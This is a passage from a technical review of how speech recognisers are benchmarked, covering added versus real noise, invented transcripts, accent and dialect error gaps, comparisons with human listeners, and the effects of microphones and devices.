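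Natural recordings include the Lombard effect and everything else a simulation leaves out. But nobody can set their noise level or know exactly what caused an error. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to benchmarks that rely only on natural recordings in *Speech Robust Bench*. If a recogniser does badly on Common Voice, the cause could be a cheap microphone, background noise or the pronunciation of second-language speakers.

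Recording the same conversation with close and distant microphones, as in the AMI collection of meetings, recovers some of the control because the words and the moment are the same. In *Beyond the Lab*, Pind (2026) quotes George Saon of IBM Research as finding 2.5 to 4 times as many errors with AMI's distant microphones as with its close ones, depending on the recogniser. As a compromise between the two approaches, a laboratory can also use standard loudspeaker rigs to play noise around a person as they speak.

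### What the benchmarks found

Shah and colleagues assembled 114 perturbations of audiobooks and talks. These include recorded background noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, echo, changes in speed and pitch, special effects and deliberate attacks. They also included real recordings from CHiME-6 and AMI. Their main score is the rise in word error rate, adjusted so that errors on slightly damaged sound count more than errors on badly damaged sound.

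The large version of Whisper came first, with an average of 13.0. NVIDIA's Canary, which led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, came fifth with 17.5, although it made fewer errors on clean speech (6.0% against 8.0%). Their scores were close on background noise (3.1 for Whisper and 4.4 for Canary) but far apart on echo (4.5 and 15.3). The average gives special effects such as tremolo as much weight as background noise, which makes little sense for a call centre, but leaving the effects out would not change either system's place. A more serious limit is that the background noise stops at 10 dB, so the benchmark is little guide to performance in places where the noise is as loud as the speaker.

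Tay and colleagues built the WildASR benchmark from human speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It covers three factors: where people speak, who is speaking and what they say. To test the first, they applied five kinds of damage to recordings of read sentences and conversation. The table shows word error rates on the read sentences in English for two of the seven recognisers, Deepgram's Nova 2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the average for all seven.

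| Condition | Nova 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Echo (RT60 of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds) | 31.0% | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Speaker 4 to 16 metres away | 71.0% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 6.6% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 7.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Short bursts of noise between words | 8.2% | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Clipping | 60.4% | 7.9% | 15.6% |

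Nova 2 performs well on phone lines but very badly at a distance, so a buyer who tested it only on calls would not find out how it performs in a meeting room. The averages are also misleading. At a distance, the average is 15.8% for all seven recognisers but about 6.6% without Nova 2. On average, landline coding also appears to do more harm than GSM, which would be surprising. That difference must come from one or more of the other five recognisers, because neither Nova 2 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro shows it.

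Tay and colleagues also studied how errors increase as echo gets stronger. For Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the overall error rate rose gradually, but the 90th percentile of error rates across recordings rose much faster. The team suggests treating the point where that percentile starts to climb steeply as the limit for safe use. In a meeting room, this would mean moving the microphone closer before a tenth of the sentences become useless, even if the average error rate is still acceptable.

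The best result for older Chinese speakers was an 18.6% error rate, more than six times the worst for older English speakers. Language is probably not the only reason, because the English group starts at age 50, whereas the Chinese recordings are conversations with very old people. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten wordings of the same transcription request. The wording hardly mattered in English, but on Chinese children's speech the error rate had a standard deviation of 46.1 percentage points across the wordings. Tests of this kind of system therefore have to control the written instruction as carefully as the audio.

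The third axis covers very short utterances, sentences cut off in the middle, and switching between languages. Error rates on short English utterances ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. This matters a good deal for voice control, where commands such as "stop" and "next" are short.

Using English, Italian and German speech, Katkov and colleagues compared the effects of white noise, pitch changes and time-stretching with those of noise recorded in offices, cafés and traffic. Larger models generally held up better, but changes in speed and pitch still hurt their performance. Results were steadier in Italian and German than in English, perhaps because spelling follows pronunciation more closely in those languages. The researchers added the recorded noise to the speech by computer, so even these tests do not capture how people speak in a noisy café.

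To measure the effect of echo alone, Goswami (2026) tested five versions of Whisper on 1,600 pairs of clean and echoing audiobook recordings in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*. Echo raised the word error rate by between 2.31 percentage points for the largest version and 15.50 for the smallest. These figures are doubtful. On clean speech, the medium version has a word error rate of 30.06% but a character error rate of only 1.90%. Each wrong word contains at least one wrong character, so with words of about five letters, the word error rate should not be much more than six times the character error rate. Here it is nearly sixteen times. *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami's sister project, also uses audiobooks and gives the small version an error rate of 5.20% on clean speech, against 35.88% here. A scoring fault is the most likely explanation. The paper also calls its room responses "real", although the title of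 the collection they come from describes them as simulated. It seems safe to conclude that echo hurts small models more, but the size of the difference is unclear.

Treble Technologies (2026) and Hugging Face launched the Far-Field ASR leaderboard in June to test speech recognition when the speaker is at least about a metre away. According to Pind, who founded Treble, the test starts with speech recorded in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb all echo. Treble's software then places the voices in simulated homes, offices, classrooms and meeting rooms, with still and moving speakers, and adds measured noise. *FFASR Leaderboard*, a set of personal notes on the project, lists nine conditions, four of which count towards the ranking. In the quietest far-field condition, speech is more than 14 dB louder than the noise, and in the middle one it is 8 to 12 dB louder. According to the notes,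 error rates in the noisiest band are consistently several times those for close speech.

Treble sells acoustic simulation, so it benefits when people trust simulated tests. But the leaderboard also includes conditions measured in physical rooms, so outsiders can see how far the two differ. The launch statement mentions competing speech, but Pind's later list of the benchmark's contents doesn't include a second talker. WildASR has no overlapping speech either, so both benchmarks largely leave out what may be the hardest kind of noise.

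### Does a synthetic test predict results in the field?

Suppose a seller shows that a recogniser loses little accuracy when engineers add noise, echo and phone coding to clean speech. To conclude that it will also do well in a real café or clinic, a buyer has to accept four premises:

1. The added changes include the ones that cause errors in use.
2. Each imitation does about as much harm as the real thing.
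3. Changes that do little harm separately also do little harm together.
4. Systems that handle the imitations better than their accuracy on clean speech would predict also do better in use.

The usual changes to test recordings may not cover enough real conditions, such as competing voices and the Lombard effect, in which people change how they speak in noise. Imitations also vary in quality. Whisper made far fewer errors on synthetic children's voices than on real ones, and *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* cites a comparison in which Whisper beat native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in naturalistic pub noise.

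WildASR provides strong evidence that conditions interact. Short bursts of noise between words raised the average English error rate by 2.5 points on read sentences and by 67.7 points on conversation. The increase was not due to one bad system. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, averaged 3.8% across the four languages on clean read sentences and 61.2% on conversation with noise bursts. Testing the bursts only on read speech would have made them seem harmless.

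The best-known evidence against the last premise comes from images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as blur and artificial fog. Others used unaltered pictures from new sources. Since more accurate classifiers tend to do better everywhere, the researchers measured what they call effective robustness:

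effective robustness = accuracy in the new condition − accuracy expected from the standard test.

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the results of ordinary classifiers. If classifiers that score 80% on the standard test usually score 70% on new photographs, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 73% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

Classifiers that did unusually well on synthetic corruptions were barely more likely to do unusually well on a fresh set of ordinary photographs. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between doing unusually well against deliberate attacks and on the fresh photographs was −0.05. Taori and colleagues caution that they averaged many corruptions together, and that some individual ones, such as blur, predicted better. Their natural tests also covered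 only a few of the ways pictures can differ.

Later speech results are more encouraging. Shah and colleagues' main English results cover nine recognisers, which rank in almost the same order by how much accuracy they lose with added background noise as by how much they lose with distant microphones at real dinner parties and meetings. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.95. Losses with added white noise correlate less closely with losses on the real recordings (0.71), and error rates on clean speech less closely still (0.42). So testing with realistic synthetic noise seems to provide information that a clean test doesn't. But nine systems is a small sample, and much of the agreement comes from older systems that do badly in both conditions.

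The large Whisper lost 3.1 on the adjusted scale with added noise and 40.9 with distant microphones. Most of the second loss probably has little to do with noise, since Whisper lost 34.9 even with close microphones. The losses are measured against audiobooks, and people speak differently at a dinner party than when they narrate a book.

A single synthetic test can be badly misleading, as CrisperWhisper's results show. With white noise added, it had the lowest error rates of Jin and colleagues' three recognisers on the Australian speaker (10.9%) and the Indian speaker (9.5%), but it did badly on Ayllon and colleagues' noisy clips. Jin and colleagues had only one speaker per accent, and they produced their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output, which probably lowered its measured error rates.

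Synthetic tests are more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. A recogniser that fails when mild café noise is added to clear speech is unlikely to do better in a real café. If it passes, the buyer still needs recordings from the café to estimate its error rate there.

### Text that nobody spoke

Noise can also make a recogniser write sentences that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. A decoder trained to produce likely text may keep producing it when the audio contains no usable speech. Word error rate cannot measure this on a recording without speech, because the formula divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero. Testers instead measure the share of these recordings for which the system outputs any text.

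Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the recordings used. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, with the invented text often consisting of subtitle phrases or repeated acknowledgements. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% for the same model on a different set. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) uses 1,810 clips, of which 600 are music and only 42 are the quiet background sound of a room. An overall rate on such a set is a poor guide to performance in an empty office, so buyers should ask for the rate on each kind of sound. The problem is still current, since people download Whisper large-v3 about 4.6 million times a month.

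Newer systems also invent text when a recording contains no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports invented text on 25.2% of noise-only files for both Qwen3-ASR and ByteDance's Seed-ASR, and on 29.3% for FunASR. The paper describes its comparison systems as fine-tuned (given extra training), so the original versions may behave differently. At a 25% rate, a meeting recorder that sends 20 speechless clips to the recogniser would add about five invented passages to the minutes.

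Invented text is rarer in recordings that do contain speech, but harder to notice. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported finding it in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and about 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. It was more common for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) tend to do.

Speech recognisers can also hallucinate when a sentence is cut off. When a WildASR clip ended after "so Putin took the", one recogniser completed the sentence with a claim about Putin's view of the West. Tay and colleagues judged 6.1% to 12.4% of outputs on cut-off English speech to be hallucinated, depending on the system, and 20.5% to 38.5% on short utterances. Turning "delete" into "delete all" could be disastrous in software that acts on speech.

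A system's hallucination rate can be much higher or much lower than its error rate. On Chinese speech mixed with English, Nova 2 had an error rate of 33.7% but a hallucination rate of 68.4%. On short Japanese utterances, Whisper had a character error rate of 154.1% but a hallucination rate of only 9.4%. A few clips with very long runaway output could explain the Whisper result.

Developers can reduce invented text by filtering out silence before the recogniser receives it, or by changing the model. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the numbers inside Whisper's encoder, moving them away from patterns associated with invented text. This cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%, but slightly increased errors on real speech. Any such remedy may also delete faint or hesitant speech. A test needs recordings without speech to check for invented text, and recordings of quiet people who pause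 a lot to check for missing sentences, which are just as wrong.

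## Dialects, accents and second-language speech

Even when a recording has no noise or echo, a speech recogniser can make errors because of how the person talks. An accent is a pattern of pronunciation typical of a region, a group or a first language, while a dialect also has its own words and grammar. Second-language speakers carry over sounds and sentence patterns from their first language. Bilingual people often switch languages in the middle of a sentence. Some people have a speech disorder such as dysarthria, in which the muscles used for speaking are weak or hard to control.

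These produce different mistakes. Suppose five parents phone a clinic to say "My child is not well and needs a bed."

| Speaker | What the parent says | What a recogniser might write |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand accent | "needs a bed", with a vowel close to "bid" | needs a bid |
| Glasgow dialect | "My wean's no well" | My Wayne's no well |
| Spanish speaker using English | "My child no is well" | My child knows well |
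| Bilingual speaker switching languages | "Mi niño is not well" | Me Nino is not well |
| Speaker with dysarthria | the whole sentence, with blurred consonants | an unrelated sentence, or nothing |

The New Zealander used the expected words, so training on more New Zealand voices should be enough to fix the mistake. For the Glaswegian, the recogniser also needs the word "wean", which means a child, in its vocabulary. The Spanish speaker gets the most dangerous transcript, because it is fluent English with no sign that the child is ill. A language model contributes to that error, since "my child knows" is far more common than "my child no is". The recogniser fails the bilingual parent because it assumes one language for the whole call. Dysarthria can erase the differences between sounds, and then a larger vocabulary does not help.

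Some benchmarks, including WildASR, test switching between languages directly. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also does, with a set of recordings in which people switch between Tagalog and English. Its general instructions to annotators, however, were to transcribe only the target language and to keep mixed passages only where that language was clear enough.

### Which transcript is correct?

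Suppose a speaker of African American English says "she don't want none". One recogniser writes exactly that, and another writes "she doesn't want any". If the reference transcript keeps the speaker's grammar, the first recogniser has no errors and the second has a word error rate of 50%. If the reference is in standard English, the scores are reversed.

Keeping the speaker's grammar in transcripts is the better default for a test, because standardising it can change the meaning. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly, whereas "he is working" means that he is at work now. That difference could matter in a witness statement. An editor can also turn a faithful transcript into standard English later, but cannot recover the original words from a standardised one. Standardising still helps when a dialect has no agreed spelling, and it makes subtitles easier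 to read, so a maker of subtitles can report a standardised score as well.

*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) covers fourteen English accents. Its transcribers kept non-standard grammar and dialect words, such as the particles that Singaporeans add to sentences, but wrote dialect pronunciations in ordinary spelling. The transcribers used American spelling, even for British speakers. The team also wrote extra rules to reconcile the speech recognisers' different output formats, which lowered error rates by about one percentage point.

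Chinese dialects are harder to test because many have no standard writing system, so two people can reasonably write the same phrase with different characters. Tu and colleagues used transcriptions based on pronunciation for five dialects, but for Min, spoken mainly in Fujian and Taiwan, they used translations into Mandarin. A recogniser would therefore score well on Min by translating the words and poorly by transcribing them faithfully. The character error rates on Min, which ranged from 27.7% to 94.7%, measure how well each system turns Min speech into Mandarin text, which a bank in Beijing might want, rather than how well it transcribes Min. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the character error rate cannot fully show whether a system captured the meaning or the dialect expression.

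Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech* tested people and speech recognisers on Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. Both had trouble with pairs such as "het" and "'t", the full and shortened forms of the same word. A listener who understood the sentence perfectly can still lose points unless the scorer treats the two forms as equal.

### Error rates by accent

Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognisers on the speech of Black and white Americans in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), which drew wide attention to the subject. According to a summary in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025), the systems made about twice as many errors on African American English as on standard American English.

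The study was more careful than many later ones. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that it kept the same mix of genders and ages for both races. The study also checked how complex each group's sentences were and how many dialect features they contained. Black speakers from Rochester, New York, had error rates similar to those of white speakers, so race alone did not explain the gap.

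Beck and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough comparison with today. It has 128.6 hours of role-played calls between customers and agents, from 156 speakers. Twelve open recognisers averaged a 10.1% word error rate on African American English and 7.1% on general American English, about 1.4 times as many errors. This does not prove that the gap has narrowed, because the recordings and systems differ. The African American group also has only ten speakers, nine of them women.

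Other accents fared worse. The average error rate was lowest for Australians, at 6.2%, and highest for Singaporeans, at 14.8%, followed by Chinese (14.6%) and Scottish speakers (14.1%). Indian speakers had 13.9%, or 12.2% without an older version of Whisper that had 33.0%. All twelve recognisers did best on the Australians, and each had at least twice as high an error rate on its worst accent. (Beck and colleagues mention relative gaps of only 26% and 48% for two systems, but these do not match their own table, where the worst accent has more than double the errors of the best for both.)

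How the calls are cut up can matter more than the accent. The newer Whisper large-v3 had an overall error rate of 10.7% when people marked where each passage began and ended, 15.0% with the automatic method used for the accent comparison, and 42.9% when the testers cut the calls every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% with every method. Whisper's error rate for an accent therefore partly reflects how well it handles badly placed cuts.

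Tu and colleagues used YouTube videos instead of staged calls, and collected ten hours of speech for each of six English accents and six Chinese dialects. They tested 15 systems on the accents, and the lowest error rate was 7.0% for Indian English and 23.7% for Scottish English. Of the 17 systems tested on the Chinese dialects, FunASR-Realtime did best on all six, with a character error rate of 6.1% for Yue, the group that includes Cantonese, and 43.2% for Gan, spoken mainly in Jiangxi. Alibaba makes FunASR-Realtime and employs several of the researchers. The Yue and Wu recordings came from existing datasets, so developers may already have trained on them.

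Qwen3-ASR-1.7B took part in both benchmarks, which have four accents in common. These are its word error rates:

| Accent | Role-played calls | YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 14.6% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 12.4% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 24.3% |

The recogniser did almost equally well on Indian and Scottish speakers in the calls, but in the videos it made more than three times as many errors on the Scottish speakers as on the Indian ones. The software was the same, so the difference must come from the recordings, the speakers or the transcripts. Perhaps the Scots in the videos were speaking broad dialect with friends, while those in the calls spoke as they would to a stranger. The recogniser's accuracy on Scottish English varies with the test set.

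Ashungafac and colleagues tested 19 systems on English speech from Africa, a region most benchmarks neglect. Their collection has 79 hours of speech from 859 speakers in 11 countries, with 108 accents. Average error rates by country or region ranged from 21.3% for Uganda to 31.0% for Nigeria. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 16.2% for Uganda and 27.2% for Ghana, compared with 2.0% on LibriSpeech's audiobooks. CrisperWhisper, which also did badly on noisy clips, had error rates of 1.8% on LibriSpeech and 63.8% on African speakers reading aloud.

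Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. Whisper's error rate was 18.1% on African speakers reading numbers but 73.1% on sentences full of African names. Sahara V2, a recogniser trained on African English, had an error rate of 12.4% on the names. Its maker, Intron Health, employs the researchers, so the ranking calls for caution. Still, the 60-point difference suggests that a system can learn such names if its training data include them.

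### Three ways to group accents

A tester who has only a few speakers of each accent has to group accents together, and the choice of groups affects the result. Ayllon and colleagues tried three groupings on about an hour of accented English from online videos, made up of ten clips for each of 23 accents. Google's Gemini labelled the accents, and at least three people checked each label. The researchers then tested 40 speech recognisers on the clips.

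The two simplest groupings compare standard American speakers with everyone else, and native speakers with non-native ones. The third follows the linguist Braj Kachru's three circles of English. In the inner circle, which includes Britain and Australia, English is the usual first language. In the outer circle, which includes India, Nigeria and the Philippines, it is an established second language. In the expanding circle, which includes China and Japan, people learn it as a foreign language.

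The ten best recognisers had error rates of 4.4% to 7.0% on native speakers and 6.6% to 13.0% on outer-circle speakers. Among selected systems, the gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.2 percentage points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro.

Ayllon and colleagues consider the native/non-native split the most informative. Comparing Americans with everyone else can understate the gap between native and second-language speakers, because it puts other native speakers in the same group as second-language speakers. Suppose a recogniser has a 5% error rate on Americans, 5% on Australians and 10% on second-language speakers, with equal amounts of speech from each. The error rate is 5% for Americans and 7.5% for everyone else, a gap of 2.5 points. Splitting the speakers into native and non-native gives the true gap of 5 points.

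But results also vary among native accents. In Beck and colleagues' calls, the nine accents from Britain, Ireland, North America north of Mexico and Australia average 9.9% and the other five average 13.5%, a gap of 3.6 points. Within the nine, the averages range from 6.2% for Australians to 14.1% for Scots, a difference of almost 8 points, so the native average is a poor guide for Scottish callers.

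The labels are also debatable, because Kachru's circles describe countries, not individuals, and a lawyer in Lagos may have spoken English since early childhood. A buyer would do better to look at its own customers' accents, and to combine accents only where there are too few speakers to report each one separately.

### What else differs between the groups

An accent gap is measured between two sets of recordings, which usually differ in more than accent. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) compares recognisers' error rates on 57 Nepali speakers with the same systems' published rates on LibriSpeech. The text and recording conditions also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of accent. More than half of the Nepali speakers work in engineering or technology, so they may not be typical of Nepalis who speak English. *Benchmarking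 Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) has a similar problem because it uses read sentences for some languages and broadcasts or audiobooks for others. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the difficulty of a language from the effect of the recording type.

Speaking style can affect the gap in error rates between native and non-native speakers, as well as the overall error rate. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports tests of an older Dutch recogniser on people reading aloud and people talking to a machine. Compared with reading aloud, talking to the machine raised the error rate by about 13.7 points for native speakers but only 5.5 points for non-native speakers, so the gap was about 8 points smaller in the dialogue. A voice assistant developer who tested only read sentences would have overestimated the gap.

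Topic and individual speaking habits also affect accuracy. In research discussions recorded by Jin and colleagues, Whisper's error rate was 18.2% for the Australian speaker and 9.6% for the Indian speaker, the reverse of what one would expect from most studies. But there was only one speaker per accent, and the Indian speaker was a lecturer while the Australian was a student. Technical vocabulary was a major source of errors. The smallest version of Whisper got 45.8% of the specialist terms wrong, but only 7.6% of common grammatical words.

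A difference in error rates between two groups can also come from another way in which the groups differ. Herron and colleagues give the example of Fair-speech, a benchmark on which men had twice the error rate of women but were also far more likely to be African American. Suppose that a recogniser has a 10% error rate on Black speakers and 5% on white speakers, whatever their sex. If 80% of the men but only 20% of the women are Black, the average error rate is 9% for men and 6% for women. Comparing men and women of the same race would show that sex makes no difference.

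Nationality is a poor substitute for accent. Earnings-22, a benchmark of business calls, sorts speakers by their company's country, so an Indian executive at a German firm counts as German. Tu and colleagues chose their videos using evidence such as channel descriptions and comments. Beck and colleagues did better by asking speakers to name their own accent and then checking recordings. But most of their South African speakers have Zulu as their main language, so the results are weak evidence about South Africans who grew up speaking Afrikaans.

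Herron and colleagues suggest comparing results across middle-aged groups. Voices change little in middle age, so if a recogniser does much better on one of these groups than on another, something other than age is probably responsible. The same reasoning applies to accents that sound alike. In Beck and colleagues' calls, the average error rate was 9.9% for Canadians and 7.1% for general American speakers, though many listeners cannot tell the two accents apart. All twelve recognisers did worse on the Canadians. There were only 10 Canadians and 14 Americans, so the likely causes are differences in individual voices, equipment or transcription. A 3-point gap between two other accents in the same benchmark could have the same causes.

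Test sets may also exclude the speakers recognisers have the most trouble with. Tu and colleagues removed passages that were too hard to understand, and Beck and colleagues allowed only light background noise. These limits are reasonable, because scoring a recording requires a reliable transcript. But if transcribers give up more often on strong dialects, the remaining recordings will make recognisers look more accurate on those dialects than they are.

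Whether to balance every factor across groups of speakers depends on the purpose of the test. If people with low incomes tend to have worse microphones, giving everyone the same microphone isolates the effect of their voices but hides some of the errors they get in practice. An engineer looking for the cause of an accuracy gap between groups needs the controlled comparison, while a buyer needs error rates from customers using their own phones.

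Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) gave Whisper extra training on recordings of groups of Dutch speakers from the JASMIN collection. This cut the word error rate by 81% for native children, 72% for non-native children, 67% for non-native adults and 65% for older native speakers. Such large reductions would be impossible if the voices themselves were unintelligible. However, the training and test recordings come from the same collection, so Whisper could also have adapted to its microphones, topics and spelling rules.

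In Jin and colleagues' tests, extra training on GLOBE, a large collection of many English accents, made all four versions of Whisper less accurate on the research discussions. The medium version's error rate rose from 13.5% to 15.8%. Further training on recordings of the same three people's discussions brought it down to 4.5%. Whisper apparently needed training on these speakers and their subject more than on accents in general.

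### Are human listeners the right yardstick?

A recogniser's errors on a recording may not be a defect if people also struggle with it. Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers did about as well as the listeners and in some cases better, and Google Telephony did best among the recognisers. These results are initial, and the researchers found that the choice of test recordings influenced the conclusions.

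Student projects at Delft University of Technology describe similar tests in more detail. Huisman (2026) had 20 people transcribe 40 utterances by children aged 7 to 11, and also examined whether familiarity with children's speech helped them. The listeners and the recognisers had comparable results. *Human vs AI* reports that Google Telephony transcribed 40 recordings of teenagers more accurately than listeners aged 20 to 24 did. In Popa's test, people from the Netherlands sat in a quiet room with a headset and could play each of 40 Flemish clips twice. The recognisers again made fewer errors than the listeners.

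The listeners were Dutch, and someone from Ghent would probably have done better than someone from Groningen, so the result doesn't show that recognisers have solved Flemish. Local people are the fair comparison because a company in Ghent would employ them to answer its phones.

The choice of listener matters even more with speech disorders. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker whom strangers could not understand at all. Eight strangers had an average character error rate of 118%, which exceeds 100% because they added so much text the speaker had not said. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best assistant scored 42%, significantly better than a recogniser trained for this speaker. The human error rate for this voice could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 118%, depending on who listens.

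Matching human accuracy can also be a very low standard. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested listeners and three standard recognisers on the speech of one person with severe dysarthria. The listeners and the recognisers both averaged word error rates above 70%. A product that got seven words in ten wrong would be useless to that person, even if it matched a stranger's accuracy.

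Sources disagree about whether speech recognisers match human listeners. UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* describes recognisers that sometimes surpass people in noise. Beaver, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that parity does not seem to hold in real applications, especially for non-native speakers. Both can be right because they describe different speakers and conditions.

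People and recognisers with the same error rate can also make different kinds of error. In Popa's test, people made more spelling mistakes and guessed from the context, while recognisers more often wrote unrelated words. A misspelled street name is usually harmless, but an unrelated one could send the ambulance to the wrong place. These tests also don't let people ask the caller to repeat a missed word, which is one of a listener's main advantages on a real call.

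Guessing makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a listener may write the right word without having heard it. *Accented sentence and word recognition* describes a test designed to deal with this, which compares Whisper with 75 people on 300 sentences by 20 speakers, half with an American accent and half with a Mexican Spanish one. Some sentences end with a predictable word, as in "The farmer milked the cows", and others with an unlikely one, such as "nose". If the accent reduces accuracy more when the last word is unpredictable, the listener or recogniser was relying partly on context.

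Human listeners are most useful for diagnosing a gap in accuracy between accents. Suppose a recogniser has error rates of 5% on one accent and 14% on another, while listeners who know both accents well have error rates of 4% and 6%. The second set of recordings is somewhat harder for everyone, which might account for about 2 of the 9 points. The rest must have another cause, such as a lack of training data. The 14% is still what matters when deciding whether to buy the product, because if that error rate prevents callers from getting their prescriptions, it does so even if strangers would also have misunderstood them.

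### Dialect in writing

Language models also receive dialect as text, either typed by people who write as they speak or transcribed by speech recognisers that keep the speaker's grammar. A tester can write the same message in two forms and check that the medical advice is the same, since the facts are. For dialect, the pair might be "My wean's no well, whit should I dae?" and "My child is not well, what should I do?" For second-language writing, it might be "My child has fever since two days" and "My child has had a fever for two days".

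Native speakers of the dialect, or learners of the language, should write the test questions. A program that swaps words by rule can produce sentences that nobody would write, much as a speech synthesiser produced children's voices that were too easy to recognise. Testers also need to run each version of a question several times, because many language models give different answers to the same question.

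An AI system can give correct answers and still treat people differently because of their dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked them to judge the writers. The models assigned the writers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them more often. Those models are now old, but the same method can be used to test any new one.

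In a voice agent, the language model usually receives the recogniser's transcript. If the recogniser turns "he be working" into "he is working", the dialect can't affect the language model's response, but the transcript no longer shows that the man works regularly. If the recogniser keeps the dialect, the meaning survives, and the language model has to handle the dialect properly. Testing the two parts separately would miss this interaction, so a tester should also play recordings of dialect speakers to the complete agent and check what it does.

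## Microphones, cameras and computing hardware

Saying that a speech recogniser "works on any device" makes two separate claims, that it works with any microphone and that it works on any computing hardware and software. When a clinic replaces its headsets, the recogniser receives a different recording of the same voice. Even with the same recording, a different chip or program may produce a different transcript. This could happen if a supplier moves its software to cheaper servers, possibly without telling the clinic.

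A tester can check the microphone and the computing hardware separately. To compare two microphones, the tester places them side by side, records the same speech on both and transcribes the recordings on the same machine. To compare two machines, the tester transcribes a single saved recording on each. The result depends on where in the processing chain the tester saves the recording. Many phones clean up sound before any app receives it, so in practice their noise suppression counts as part of the microphone, even though it is software.

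### How microphones differ

A microphone's frequency response is how strongly it picks up each pitch. A microphone with a weak response at high pitches muffles "s" and "f", and a resonance in its housing can make a narrow band of pitches too loud. Cheap microphones may also add hiss and distort loud sounds. A device with several microphones can use beamforming, which compares when a sound reaches each microphone in order to favour sound from one direction. Built-in noise suppression can help a human listener but also remove quiet parts of speech that a recogniser needs.

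A microphone's placement can affect accuracy independently of its quality. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of dictation software, compares 100 clean sentences with versions from a distant studio microphone in quiet, with background babble, and with a television on. Any extra errors in the quiet version should come mostly from distance and the room, since a studio microphone itself degrades the sound little.

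Frequency response alone may matter less than expected. In *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated 113 frequency responses for a car microphone. They combined these with the acoustics of three cars and with noise recorded at idle, 60 km/h and 120 km/h. The smallest version of Whisper made more errors as the noise grew, but the microphone's frequency response had no measurable effect, even though some of the simulated microphones cut off everything above about 4,000 Hz, much as a phone line does.

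The design of the experiment may explain part of this. The researchers added the noise to the speech first and then applied the microphone's response to both. If a microphone halves the strength of a certain frequency, it halves both the voice and the engine noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio at that frequency stays the same. A real microphone's own hiss would lower that ratio, but the simulation left it out. The experiment also used only 20 sentences, which Buccoli and colleagues acknowledge Whisper may have seen in training. A carmaker could conclude that an uneven frequency response is probably not its main problem, but the experiment doesn't show that any cheap microphone would be good enough.

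### One conversation on three devices

Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MUSCAT*, tested real devices. They recorded six conversations about scientific papers, in each of which one person spoke English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. Three devices recorded every conversation at once. A Meeting Owl 3, which is a video-conferencing camera, and a ReSpeaker, a compact set of microphones attached to a Raspberry Pi computer, stood about midway between the speakers. One speaker also wore Meta's Aria smart glasses. Whisper then transcribed the recordings, with these word error rates:

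| Who or what cut the recording into clips | Aria glasses | Meeting Owl | ReSpeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.12% | 12.98% | 18.65% |
| PyanNet, an automatic method | 23.19% | 22.78% | 21.89% |
| SHAS, another automatic method | 27.46% | 31.16% | 28.16% |

When people split the recordings into clips, Whisper made 44% more errors on the ReSpeaker's audio than on the Owl's. When PyanNet split them automatically, Whisper made slightly fewer errors on the ReSpeaker's audio. The automatic methods often put two languages into one clip, and Whisper then translated some passages and skipped others. These errors hid the difference between the microphones. A company whose product has this problem would gain little from buying better microphones before fixing it.

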